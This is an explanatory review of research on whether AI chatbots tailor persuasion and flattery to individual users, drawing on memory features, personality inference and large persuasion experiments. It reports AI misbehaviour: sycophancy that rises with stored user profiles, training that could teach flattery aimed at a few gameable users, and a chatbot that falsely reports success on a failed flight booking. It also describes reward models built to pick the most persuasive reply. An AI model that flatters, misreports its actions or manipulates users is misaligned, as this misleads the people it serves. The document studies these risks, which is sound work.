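In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2021), the political scientist Alexander Coppock argues that different people mostly do not need different arguments, contrary to an assumption behind much of the alarm about personalised persuasion. He holds that new facts or arguments about a policy move people in the direction of the information by a small and similar amount, whatever group they belong to. Opponents of immigration who read a case for it become slightly more favourable, and so do supporters. A typical op-ed or advert shifts opinion by about five percentage points, and between a third and a half of the effect remains ten days later.

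One of Coppock's examples is an experiment with an op-ed by Senator Rand Paul in favour of a flat tax. Among people recruited through an online labour market, reading the op-ed raised support on a 1 to 7 scale by 1.13 points for Republicans and 0.54 for Democrats. Among policy professionals, the figures were 0.52 and 0.29. Both parties became more supportive, though Republicans moved about twice as far. Coppock admits that the strongest version of his thesis, in which information affects everyone identically, is false. He argues that the differences are usually too small to matter politically and that arguments rarely backfire.

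How this bears on tailoring is easiest to see in symbols. Let τ(i, k) be the effect of message k on person i, and let E be the average over people. A campaign that sends everyone the same message can achieve at most

max over k of E[τ(i, k)]

while a campaign that knows the best message for each person achieves

E[max over k of τ(i, k)].

The second figure exceeds the first only if different messages are best for different people. Suppose message A moves Republicans by 6 points and Democrats by 3, while B moves them by 4 and 2. Republicans are easier to persuade, but A is best for both groups, so tailoring gains nothing. If instead A moves Republicans by 6 points and Democrats by 4, while B moves them by 4 and 6, then in a population with equal numbers of each, either message alone averages 5 points, and giving each group its better message averages 6.

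The flat-tax result therefore doesn't show whether tailoring helps. It shows that a campaign might do well to send this op-ed to Republicans first, but not whether another op-ed would have worked better on Democrats. Coppock also makes an exception for group cues, which are messages about who supports a policy. News that congressional Republicans back a bill tends to raise support among Republican voters and lower it among Democrats. A chatbot that knew only a user's party could use such cues.

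MIT News' *Study* describes a more direct test of the value of tailoring, by Ben Tappin, David Rand and colleagues. In 2022 they showed adverts about two policies to over 23,000 people and used the responses to train a model to match adverts to viewers. They then tested it on over 5,000 more people. Choosing adverts by one characteristic, such as party, could be 70% more effective than giving everyone the advert that had done best overall. Adding further characteristics brought no extra benefit, and the advantage varied a good deal between policies. The results therefore support the sceptical case only against detailed profiling.

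Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) extend the argument to AI in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*. They point out that microtargeting depends on people reacting differently to different messages, which earlier research suggests is rare. They conclude that a language model's influence may lie in its generic messages. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* also found no clear advantage for customised messages. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found that personalisation increased persuasion by an average of less than half a percentage point.

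Critics can reply that these studies leave out the repeated feedback from the same person that makes a feed effective. Rand himself told MIT News that a company advertising products finds out whether people buy them and can keep improving its targeting, whereas a political campaign rarely learns whether it has changed someone's mind. A chatbot that sells things would be in the same position as the company. Small gains may also add up. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* estimates that matching adverts to personality would win over about 2,500 more people in every 100,000, although the estimate is based on how persuasive people found the adverts, not on measured changes of opinion.

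Sceptics can reasonably reply that if the same message is best for nearly everyone, more feedback data about each person will only confirm it. But their argument is narrow, because Coppock's evidence concerns opinions about policy and compares group averages. People's tastes in videos clearly differ, which is why personalising feeds is useful, and their tastes in chatbot replies may differ too. Even if tailoring arguments doesn't make them more persuasive, tailored replies could still win more approval or keep people talking for longer.

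### One model can flatter everyone

If people respond in similar ways, a chatbot can exploit what they have in common without knowing anything about any one of them. When a model is trained on everyone's ratings together and most users rate agreement slightly above correction, it becomes more agreeable to everyone, including people who never rate anything.

Williams and colleagues distinguish vulnerabilities that only some users have from limits that affect everyone equally, such as being unable to see what actions a chatbot has taken. If a chatbot tries to book a flight, fails and reports success, a careful user may rate it as highly as a careless one. Carroll and colleagues similarly write in their 2024 paper that, unless developers take precautions, training on human judgements can teach a model to win its judges' approval by flattering them, sounding authoritative or leaving out awkward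 facts.

This argument draws on writers who were mostly making other points. Hackenburg and Margetts attribute language models' influence to generic messages, but they are discussing persuasion, not approval. Williams and Carroll treat agreeing with everyone as one form of a broader problem that also includes targeting. The best-known real case is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 after the model became noticeably more sycophantic.

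The obvious objection is that a shared model can still treat users differently, because their words and stored notes differ. Let δ(h) be how much flattery changes the chance that user h gives a good rating, and let c be the text the model receives. A model with no information about its users gains from flattery only if the average of δ(h) over all users is above zero, but a model that can use c gains wherever that average is above zero among users with similar text.

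Suppose that 2% of users are gameable. Flattery raises their chance of giving a good rating by 0.30 and lowers everyone else's by 0.10. Flattering everybody would change the average by

0.02 × 0.30 − 0.98 × 0.10 = −0.092

so training would discourage it. Flattering only the gameable users would change the average by 0.02 × 0.30 = +0.006. Pooled training could then produce a model that is frank with most people and flatters the few who reward it.

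The case for the shared-danger view is that a gain of 0.006 is small and that other reward signals, such as those for accuracy and safety, may outweigh it. The model also has to recognise gameable users from their text and meet enough of them in training. Most people's fondness for praise produces a much stronger and more consistent signal. But both effects could occur together, with a model flattering everyone a little and certain people a lot. The difference matters for how developers test, because tests on typical users can catch a model that flatters everyone but could miss one that flatters only 2% of them.

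### Adaptation mostly serves users

Developers tend to start with the uses of personalisation. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind list education, accessibility, keeping up with changes in what a user wants, and serving people whose values differ. OpenAI's example of the photographer who gets advice suited to their camera is similarly ordinary. Without personalisation, everyone gets the same answer, which disappoints those who would have preferred a different one.

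Influence is not always harmful, either. Carroll and colleagues note that influencing the user may be the main purpose of a tutor or a therapy chatbot. A tutor, for example, is useful only if it changes what its pupils believe.

The other argument for this view is that users can control the process. Ruth, the nurse with a sleep problem, can read and delete the chatbot's note about her night shifts. ChatGPT's "custom instructions" and Gemini's "personal context" let people decide what to tell the system about themselves. ByteDance's recommender, by contrast, represents each user partly as a row of numbers that the user couldn't interpret.

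Few researchers hold this view without reservations. Akbulut and colleagues also review evidence that recommenders can shape people's preferences instead of adapting to them, and may steer people against their long-term interests. They cite Kirk and colleagues, and Bogen, for the concern that personalised chatbots could have similar effects. In a pilot for their study, the chatbot sometimes heightened the emotional tone of conversations about relationships. The researchers corrected this by rewriting the model's instructions, which participants could not do.

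User control works as a safeguard only if people notice undue influence and want to stop it. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies in which a pop-up warned people about adverts that matched their personality. The matched adverts kept a persuasive advantage despite the warnings.

A deeper problem is that a system may change what its users want to control. Carroll and colleagues imagine a user, Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later tells it to forget that and help her order some. To do what she wants now, the assistant must break her earlier instruction. Suppose it also learned in training that soothing her worries about health made her more satisfied than encouraging good habits. Alice may end up content with it and see no reason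 to change its settings, even though her earlier self would have been horrified.

The paper considers a strict test for such cases. A system's behaviour passes only if every version of the user that the system could bring about would consider that behaviour at least as good as having no system. Sometimes the only behaviour that passes is doing nothing. The paper compares eight rules for deciding whose preferences count, and finds that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. It expresses cautious optimism, since people manage to help one another acceptably without having settled the question.

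Defenders of user control can also point out that a warning leaves the tailored message in place, while deleting a note removes some of the information that made tailoring possible. Deletion is a good safeguard against unwanted use of stored facts but a weak one against sycophancy, because it does not affect what the user types in the current conversation and cannot undo behaviour the model learned from other people's ratings.

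### The factual questions

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as whether Alice's earlier or later wishes should count. The rest is about six factual questions.

1. What can a chatbot work out about a person from conversations and stored notes? If it learns mostly facts and interests, it may be no better than a feed at finding weaknesses. The fear that chatbots will be worse requires it to recognise susceptibilities.

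2. Does a message written for one person persuade that person better than a good message written for anyone? Coppock's argument predicts little difference. A large difference, particularly one that grew with the amount of personal data, would count heavily against it.

3. What happens when people use a personalised chatbot for days or weeks? They might come to confide in it or rely on it in ways that experiments with a single message would miss. Changes that appear just as strongly without personalisation would point to the effect of chatbots in general.

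4. Does training on ratings teach a model to treat gameable users differently from everyone else? This is the main point of conflict between those who fear targeting and those who expect one manner for all. The answer depends on how rare such users are, how recognisable they are from what they write, and how strongly other parts of the training push back.

5. When a company has released a model that training made too agreeable, whom did it affect, and how did anyone find out? A fault that appeared across all kinds of conversation would support the idea of a shared danger.

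6. What do companies optimise their chatbots for, and over what period? Ratings of single replies encourage flattery and concealment. Targets such as how often people return would bring chatbots closer to the long-horizon recommenders in the simulations, and fitting a model to each user's own responses would bring them closer still.

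## What chatbots infer and remember about their users

A chatbot's record of a user consists mostly of what the user has written, which can include reasons, plans and worries that don't appear in a short-video feed's record of reactions to clips. ChatGPT is the best-documented case, because OpenAI has described its memory features and more than a thousand users have given researchers their chat histories.

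### What ChatGPT can draw on

On 5 May 2026 OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), the new model makes better use of past chats, uploaded files and, if the user has connected it, Gmail. In the company's example, someone in San Francisco asks for a new tea place to try. The old model used the city to list well-known shops. The new model drew on a teahouse the user often visits and a preference for Taiwanese tea over sugary bubble tea. Paying users got this personalisation first, and free users got it in June with a smaller set of past chats.

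In June, OpenAI also released the new version of the background process that summarises past chats. Until then, the process had supplemented the list of saved notes, because OpenAI did not consider it good enough to work alone. Users can now read a summary of what the process has produced and correct it.

However, according to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the summary may omit details that are less relevant or that come from sources not listed individually. The list of sources under a personalised reply may also leave out some of what shaped it. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT bring a subject up less often but does not delete the information. To remove a fact, a user has to delete the saved note, the chat in which it came up, and any copy in a file or connected app.

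This weakens the argument that users can control the process. Ruth, the nurse who works nights, could once find and delete a single note about her shifts. The same fact may now also be in a summary, several old chats and her email. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) noted that the May changes could increase people's reliance on ChatGPT and its access to their lives.

### What the saved notes contain

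*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who had requested their data under European privacy law and donated it. The data from 65 of them included notes ChatGPT had saved, 2,050 in all.

ChatGPT had created 96% of these notes without a request from the user. The researchers searched the message before each note for words such as "remember", "save" and "forget", and found them in only 4% of cases. This search misses requests that users phrase differently. But in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) also searched for phrases in Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu and allowed for misspellings, and they found that ChatGPT had created 95% of 7,051 notes without a request. Their data came from 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan.

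In the first study, 52% of the notes contained psychological information. Dash and colleagues counted seven kinds of mental state. Most of the psychological notes were not especially intimate, since 73% recorded a desire, a category that includes ordinary preferences and goals. Only 14% recorded an emotion, or about 7% of all notes. The more revealing ones included a note that the user felt lonely at times despite having friends and family, and another that described a fear of failure over career decisions.

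Personal data, as European law defines it, appeared in 28% of the notes, and 7% contained data from the special categories that the law protects more strictly, most often health data. Under OpenAI's policy, ChatGPT should not save sensitive information unless the user asks, yet 35% of participants had health information in their notes. These figures are less certain than the psychological ones because GPT-4o, which labelled both, agreed with human annotators 74% of the time on the legal categories, compared with 93% on the psychological ones.

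Zaman and Hoque classed 41% of the notes in their data as health disclosures, but nearly two thirds of those gave only facts such as age, gender or occupation. In rarer, more worrying cases, ChatGPT had turned a question about a passing symptom into a note about a lasting condition, and one note recorded that a user was being treated for opioid addiction.

Most notes are faithful to what people said. Dash and colleagues report that 84% are grounded in users' own words, but the measure is generous. It is the share of a note's words that appear anywhere in the user's history, including earlier notes, and a false note can reuse the user's words. The overlap was 47% when each note was compared with only the message that triggered it. In a stricter check, GPT-4o judged whether each note followed from the user's history. It rated 77% of them as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences and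 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. For instance, one user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT noted that the user likes Nirvana. Some of the apparently unsupported notes may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o did not see.

A recommender can't distinguish a horror fan from an anxious person if both finish the same frightening clips, but a chatbot may have a note that one of them is frightened. The note doesn't record how that person responds to a frightening message, which is the one thing the feed measures. Both studies cover only the older saved notes, so they can't show what is in the new background summaries, which draw on more material.

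### Inferring what users have not said

A model might also infer traits that a user never mentions. Researchers usually test this with the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and other negative emotions). People fill in a questionnaire, a model estimates the same traits from their writing, and the researchers calculate the correlation r between the two sets of scores. An r of 0 means the estimates are useless, and an r of 1 means they match the questionnaire perfectly apart from scale.

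Correlations are hard to picture, but they can be converted. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, the chance that the model puts a person on the correct side of the average is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

which is 50% for pure guessing.

| Text the model used | Correlation r | Correct side of the average |
|---|---|---|
| A person's last 200 Facebook updates | 0.29–0.33 | 59–61% |
| A chat in which the bot probed for personality | 0.44 on average | 64% |
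| Two kinds of less directed chat | 0.19 and 0.11 on average | 56% and 53% |
| A guided personality interview | 0.38–0.58 | 62–70% |

The Facebook test comes from *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (2023), which used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The middle two rows come from *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024), and the last from *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026).

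Chatbots therefore judge personality moderately well when used to assess someone, but infer little about it when they only answer questions. Newer models with access to months of chats may do better than these figures suggest. But a request to fix a spreadsheet contains limited information about the person making it, however good the model is.

Users' own opinions are a poor check on such inferences. In the guided interviews, participants rated the questionnaire and the chatbot equally accurate, at about 4 out of 5, even though the two methods gave significantly different scores for agreeableness and extraversion. People may accept a plausible description of themselves even if it is wrong.

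Broad personality traits are only a rough guide to what a person is susceptible to. Someone with a high neuroticism score is more likely to be prone to worry, but the score doesn't show what they worry about or which reply would exploit that worry.

### Predicting which arguments will persuade someone

A more direct test is to predict how a person will respond to a particular argument. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles*, tried this with data from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to comments that change their minds. The task was to predict which comments would earn one, given the poster's earlier activity on Reddit.

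In this system, one model reads the post and writes a search query about the poster, such as whether this person puts individual freedom above collective benefit in healthcare. The software uses the query to find relevant items in the poster's history. A second model condenses those items into a short profile, and a third uses the post, the comment and the profile to predict whether the comment will succeed. Park and colleagues trained the first two models by favouring the queries and profiles that led to correct predictions.

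Their main result uses the F1 score, which combines two rates. Precision, P, is the share of predicted successes that really succeeded, and recall, R, is the share of real successes that the model predicted:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

When Llama-3.3-70B made the predictions, the profiles raised its F1 score from 0.33 to 0.47. A model would score 0.47 if, for example, 47% of the successes it predicted were real and it predicted 47% of all real successes.

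The F1 score depends on how readily a model answers "yes", so it can change a lot even when the model's ability to tell good comments from bad ones barely changes. The study also reports a measure without this problem, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen successful comment above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. For the same model, this ranking measure rose only from 65% to 68%. With GPT-4o mini, F1 rose from 0.25 to 0.28, while the ranking measure fell from 64% to 63%.

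Most of the predictive power therefore came from the post and the comment, and information about the person added at most a few points. This fits the view that a good argument tends to persuade most people, although better methods might make personal information more useful. Profiles built from demographic facts did worse than the trained profiles with every predictor.

Park and colleagues ranked the items in each person's history by how much they helped each of three predictive models. Any two models shared only about a quarter of their top five items, and their overall rankings were almost unrelated. No single kind of information, such as values or emotional characteristics, helped consistently. If each person had a few clear weak points, the models should have found the same items useful. The system may therefore have been learning what helps a particular model make a prediction more than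 what moves a particular person.

The data also come from people who had asked strangers to change their minds. Other users wrote the comments without seeing the profiles, so the study cannot show how well a chatbot could tailor an argument to a profile.

### How replies change when the model has information about the user

Even a chatbot that is poor at inferring what its users are like may treat them differently once it has notes on them. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) tested this with real conversations in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. For about two weeks, 38 students at American colleges asked their everyday questions to a chatbot running GPT 4.1 Mini. On average, each student asked 90 questions on ten different days, producing about 34,000 tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes.

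The researchers then looked for two kinds of sycophancy. "Agreement sycophancy" means being overly affirmative or flattering. To measure it, they took ten conflicts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They rewrote each one as something any student might plausibly ask, ending with a question such as "Was I wrong?" GPT-4o classified a reply as sycophantic only if it suggested no wrongdoing. Its classifications matched the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time.

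Five models answered these questions with no context, with a student's full conversation, and with a memory profile that a model distilled from that conversation.

| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with the student's conversation | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
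| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

In three models, a profile had a much larger effect than the conversation it summarised, even though it contained less information. One likely reason is that only the profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply. Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may matter more than the information about the user.

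Two further results suggest that much of the rise in agreement comes from a general shift in manner, not flattery fitted to the individual. Students had rated how well two of the models described their personalities, and higher ratings did not go with significantly more agreement. Synthetic conversations about facts and writing tasks, which contained nothing about the student, also raised agreement, by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout, 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5 in GPT 4.1 Mini. The Llama figure is the least reliable, because long inputs sometimes made that model produce gibberish and the researchers had to exclude 55% of its synthetic contexts.

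The results differed for the second kind, "perspective sycophancy". Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each explained a possible government policy on topics such as immigration and taxes, with and without the student's conversation. The students rated how close each explanation came to their own political views on a scale from 1 to 4. Adding the conversation made no significant difference on average, but the explanations moved towards the student's views when the model could infer what those views were. When the student judged the model's description of their politics "very accurate", its explanations were rated about a quarter to half a point closer than when the model could infer nothing. GPT 4.1 Mini described the politics of 71% of the students at least somewhat accurately, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so for 45%. The same students rated both the descriptions and the explanations, so a tendency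 among some students to rate generously could account for part of this link.

A chatbot therefore needs information about a person to mirror their politics, but not to tell them they did nothing wrong. However, the study was small, and the researchers built its memory profiles with a method from earlier research, not a commercial product's memory system.

A larger experiment at Meta also found that personal information plays a bigger role in agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, wrote 3,298 messages for invented users, each designed to get the model to agree with a doubtful claim. They counted only inappropriate agreement, in which the model fails to challenge a claim that needs correcting. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate of such agreement by an average of 7 percentage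 points across 14 models. A different user's profile had little effect, so the profile's content evidently mattered. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

This test was harsher than ordinary use because the profiles were complete and sat right next to the question. When a long conversation about maths, science and coding separated the profile from the question, the profile added 3.9 points. A larger difference appeared without any profile. Models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages whose writers seemed unwilling to hear disagreement, and with 14% of those whose writers seemed open to it.

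Personal information about a user makes chatbots more agreeable in some tasks but not in others. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, attached random descriptions of a user's age, work and personality to questions for nine models, without telling the models how to use them. The replies generally became more emotionally supportive. On questions from the same Reddit forum that Jain and colleagues used, the models were about as likely to hold the user responsible with the descriptions as without them. They challenged the user's view of the problem more often when giving personal advice, but became more open to the user's position in debates. The Reddit result differs from that of Jain and colleagues, possibly because the models were not told to personalise their replies.

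A stored note of a user's opinion can distort a chatbot's answers more than a stored description of the user's personality. When *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) placed a note containing a user's mistaken belief before factual questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rate of sycophantic answers to the same questions rose from 24.3% to 52.3%.

### Adaptation without training on the individual

None of these experiments trained a model on the person it was answering. Four of the five models in Jain and colleagues' study had never exchanged a message with the students. Gemini 2.5 Pro received a profile drawn from someone's conversations with GPT 4.1 Mini, and its first reply to that person was more likely to be sycophantic.

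This is possible because a chatbot samples its reply y from a probability distribution π(y | x, m), where x is the conversation and m is the stored information. Training fixes how the probabilities depend on m, for every m the model might receive. If Ruth's notes change, the probabilities of different replies change too, but the model's weights stay the same. The model has learned from other people's text and ratings how to reply to someone described as anxious, and it applies this to Ruth.

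A short-video feed improves its estimate of a viewer by comparing its predictions with what the viewer does. A chatbot with memory makes no such prediction to check, so if ChatGPT wrongly notes that a user wants reassurance, the note can keep shaping replies until the user corrects it or the software revises it. The process also doesn't measure whether reassurance makes the user return more often.

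If she thanks the chatbot for a soothing answer, her thanks still become part of x as text, and the memory system may record a preference for that kind of answer. OpenAI tests its memory system partly on whether replies follow users' preferences, including implicit ones. Following preferences helps a vegetarian who wants recipes, but it could also produce sycophancy tailored to someone who prefers not to hear bad news, even without a reward signal from that person.

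OpenAI may also use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models, unless the user has switched this off. Training on Ruth's notes would then affect how a later model answers other people with similar notes.

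## Whether tailored AI messages persuade better than generic ones

A chatbot with information about a person can tailor an argument to them. Experiments suggest that this usually persuades people only slightly better than a good argument written for anyone. In the largest experiment, personal data raised the persuasion effect by an average of 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, while AI models without the data moved people by 8.5 points. Some smaller experiments found larger gains, but their estimates are less precise, and several measured how persuasive a message seemed instead of whether it changed anyone's mind.

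To measure the benefit of tailoring, an experiment has to compare messages that differ only in that respect. Let T be the persuasion effect of a message written for its recipient, G that of a generic message from the same writer, and M that of a message written for a different sort of person. The gain from tailoring is T − G. Some researchers compare matched messages with mismatched ones, which gives

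T − M = (T − G) + (G − M)

and so includes any harm from the mismatch. Others compare tailored AI messages with arguments by humans, so their results also reflect how well the AI argues in general.

The available meta-analysis provides almost no evidence on whether tailoring helps, because only one of its 12 comparisons involved personalisation. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) compared language models with human persuaders, using seven studies with 17,422 participants. On average, the models were more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from −0.05 to 0.09. Language models and people therefore persuaded about equally well overall, though results varied a lot between studies.

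### Estimates from before language models

Political campaigns microtargeted voters long before chatbots existed, and researchers disagreed about how well it worked. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) cites 59 randomised experiments by Coppock, Hill and Vavreck as a reason to doubt that it worked well. In those experiments, political adverts had small effects regardless of the message or who saw it.

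The advert experiments by Tappin, Rand and colleagues found a larger benefit from targeting, at least by a single characteristic such as party. The researchers first measured how people responded to each advert, then used the results to decide who should see which advert. In most AI experiments, by contrast, the model receives a profile and an instruction to be persuasive. It has to predict from its training what will work on such a person, without any record of what has worked before.

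### Single messages

In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT write messages for people with particular psychological traits. Their seven sub-studies, with 1,788 participants, covered political appeals, health messages and adverts for consumer products. The traits included the Big Five, political orientation, moral foundations (the moral values a person cares about most) and regulatory focus (whether possible gains or losses motivate a person more). Personalised messages influenced attitudes and intended behaviour more than non-personalised ones.

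The range of topics and traits makes it less likely that the result depends on one well-chosen example. But the sub-studies averaged only about 255 people each, and people do not always do what they intend.

Simchon and colleagues, in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, also found that political adverts did better when they matched the reader's personality. The researchers used ratings of how persuasive the adverts seemed, so their estimate is accurate only if a higher rating means a correspondingly greater change of mind.

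Hackenburg and Margetts measured opinions directly. Participants entered demographic and political details into a web application, which inserted the details into a prompt for GPT-4. The model then wrote each person a message about one of four political issues. Among 8,587 participants, tailored messages raised agreement by 4.83 points and generic ones by 6.20. A difference of that size could easily arise by chance (P = 0.226), so it does not show that tailoring made messages less persuasive. The P value implies a 95% interval of roughly −3.6 to +0.8 points for the gain from tailoring, which is evidence against a large benefit but compatible with a small one. Varying the number and type of personal details did not change this overall result.

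Donations are a stricter test of persuasion than agreement with a statement, because donors give up money. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) showed each participant six short social media posts for cancer charities. Participants could keep a ten-cent bonus or divide it among the charities. Human writers wrote half of the posts and GPT-4.5 wrote the other half. Each participant saw generic posts, posts tailored to people of their own age group, gender, politics and religiosity, and posts tailored to people with the opposite characteristics. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man might see a post aimed at young, non-religious, left-leaning women.

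In the first experiment, with 658 participants, tailored posts raised no more money than generic ones, while mismatched posts raised less. In the second, with 642 participants, the average tailored post received 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic posts and 11.0% for mismatched ones. The gain was about a quarter of a cent per post. Some of this money may have been diverted from the other charities, since all six shared the same ten cents.

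These figures combine human and AI posts. GPT-4.5's posts were the same in both experiments, but the human writers were different. Those in the first experiment had academic training in behavioural science, while those in the second were ordinary Americans who wrote for people like themselves and competed for a bonus. The second group's knowledge of people like themselves might explain why tailoring helped only in that experiment. However, Caffier and colleagues found no significant difference between the effects of human and AI tailoring on donations.

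Participants also rated how persuasive each post was on a 7-point scale. In the second experiment, GPT-4.5's posts scored 4.93 when tailored, 4.94 when generic and 4.55 when mismatched. Using these ratings for T, G and M,

T − M = 0.38 and T − G = −0.01

so a study that compared only matched and mismatched posts would have found a clear effect of tailoring that was really the harm done by a bad match. By the same logic, a chatbot that relies on a false note about its user could be less persuasive than one with no notes at all.

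### Debates and conversations

A conversation lets an AI model respond to objections, so personal data might be more useful there. In the most often cited experiment on this, Salvi and colleagues recruited 900 Americans and ran 600 short online debates on questions such as whether pupils should wear school uniforms. Participants debated either another person or GPT-4. In half the conditions, the opponent received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers prompted GPT-4 to use these facts "astutely". Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

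The best-known result compares GPT-4 with personal data to human opponents without it. The odds of a participant ending up in greater agreement with the opponent (the chance that this happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) were 81.2% higher with GPT-4. Because the comparison was with humans, this figure includes any general advantage GPT-4 had in debating as well as any effect of personalisation. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) nevertheless presents it as the gain from personalisation over a persuader without personal data.

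GPT-4 without personal data had odds 21.9% higher than human opponents. The part due to the data is therefore

1.812 / 1.219 = 1.487

or an increase of 48.7%. Salvi and colleagues originally reported that this increase was statistically significant, with P = 0.04. In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, reported that they had made a calculation error. The correct value is P = 0.07, with a 95% interval from −2.9% to +127.6%. They now state that the comparison cannot conclusively establish an advantage for personalisation.

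If R is the ratio of two persuaders' odds, the first is more persuasive in R / (1 + R) of the cases that are not ties. This gives 64.4% for personalised GPT-4 against humans, matching the original paper. For GPT-4 with personal data against GPT-4 without it, the formula gives about 60%, with an interval from 49% to 69%. The experiment is therefore consistent with either a substantial benefit from personalisation or no benefit.

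Other details of the study offer only limited support for a benefit from tailoring. The human debaters did no better when they had the same data, though they had just a few minutes to use it. A text analysis found hardly any difference in style between GPT-4's arguments with and without the data. Salvi and colleagues suspect that the model chose different issues to raise, but they did not establish this. They also assigned participants to a side at random, so many were defending a position they did not hold and may have been easier to persuade than people defending their real views.

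In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle and colleagues ran two experiments in which AI argued against people's existing opinions. All the AI approaches changed attitudes, but customising the message or letting people interact with the AI was not much more persuasive than a single generic message.

### The largest experiment

Hackenburg and colleagues ran three studies with 76,977 British adults, who together discussed 707 political positions with 19 AI models. A conversation typically lasted seven turns and nine minutes. The researchers measured agreement on a 0 to 100 scale before and after the conversation and compared the results with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

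Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models personal data in several ways. In the first study, the prompt contained the participant's initial rating and a written explanation of it. Later studies added the participant's age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge, trust in AI, confidence in the opinion and rating of how important the issue was to them. They also fine-tuned some models on persuasive conversations, about half of which came with such data. Finally, they trained a reward model to predict how much each possible reply would change a participant's opinion. The chatbot drafted 12 or 20 replies at every turn, and the software sent the one with the highest prediction. In the personalised version, the reward model's input included the participant's data.

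Across all methods, personal data raised the persuasion effect by 0.43 points, with a 95% interval from 0.22 to 0.64. This is fairly strong evidence that tailoring has some effect. The 11 separate estimates for different models and methods ranged from −0.20 to +0.94 points. Several had intervals that extended well above one point, so a gain of one or two points remains possible in particular conditions.

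The reward model learned from measured changes of opinion, as did Tappin and colleagues' system for choosing adverts. In an average of the published estimates that gives more weight to the more precise ones, personal data added 0.67 points where a reward model chose the replies and 0.36 points where it did not. This difference is consistent with a system using personal data better after learning what persuades people, but it is only 0.31 points, with a margin of error of about half a point, so it may be due to chance.

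### What 0.43 points amounts to

If a person's agreement starts at 40, a generic conversation in these studies would raise it to 48.5 on average, and one using personal data would raise it to about 48.9. The data therefore add about 5% to the effect. For models that move people by 8 to 12 points, they add between 3.6% and 5.4%.

A month after conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the original persuasion effect remained. If the gain from personal data faded at the same rate, less than 0.2 points of it would be left after a month.

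The figure is an average change on a scale of agreement, so it does not mean that 0.43% of people changed sides. It could also conceal a larger effect on a minority. If personal data moved 4.3% of people by an extra ten points and made no difference to everyone else, the average would be

0.043 × 10 = 0.43

just as it would if everyone moved by an extra 0.43 points. People who fear that chatbots will exploit susceptibilities are mainly concerned about the first possibility, and an average cannot rule it out.

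Other changes to the models had much larger effects in the same studies:

| Change | Change in persuasion effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Giving the model personal data | +0.43 |
| Telling it to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | +2.29 |
| Letting a reward model choose the replies of open models, which researchers can retrain | +2.32 |
| Letting a reward model choose the replies of commercial models | +0.63 |
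| Using ten times as much computing to pre-train the model (estimate from the overall trend) | +1.59 |
| Holding a conversation instead of showing one message | +2.94 for GPT-4o, +3.60 for GPT-4.5 |
| Using GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 |

The last row compares two versions of the same commercial product. With no persuasion training from the researchers, the August 2024 version moved people by 8.62 points and the March 2025 version by 11.76. The newer version was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 (10.51 points) and Grok-3 (9.05), although both of those models are thought to be considerably larger. The table's 3.50-point difference also includes the conversations in which a reward model chose the replies.

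Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the gap between the two versions to OpenAI's post-training, whose details are not public. Routine changes to a general-purpose chatbot thus made about eight times as much difference as personal data did. The March version came out before the sycophantic update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, so these figures do not measure how persuasive that update was.

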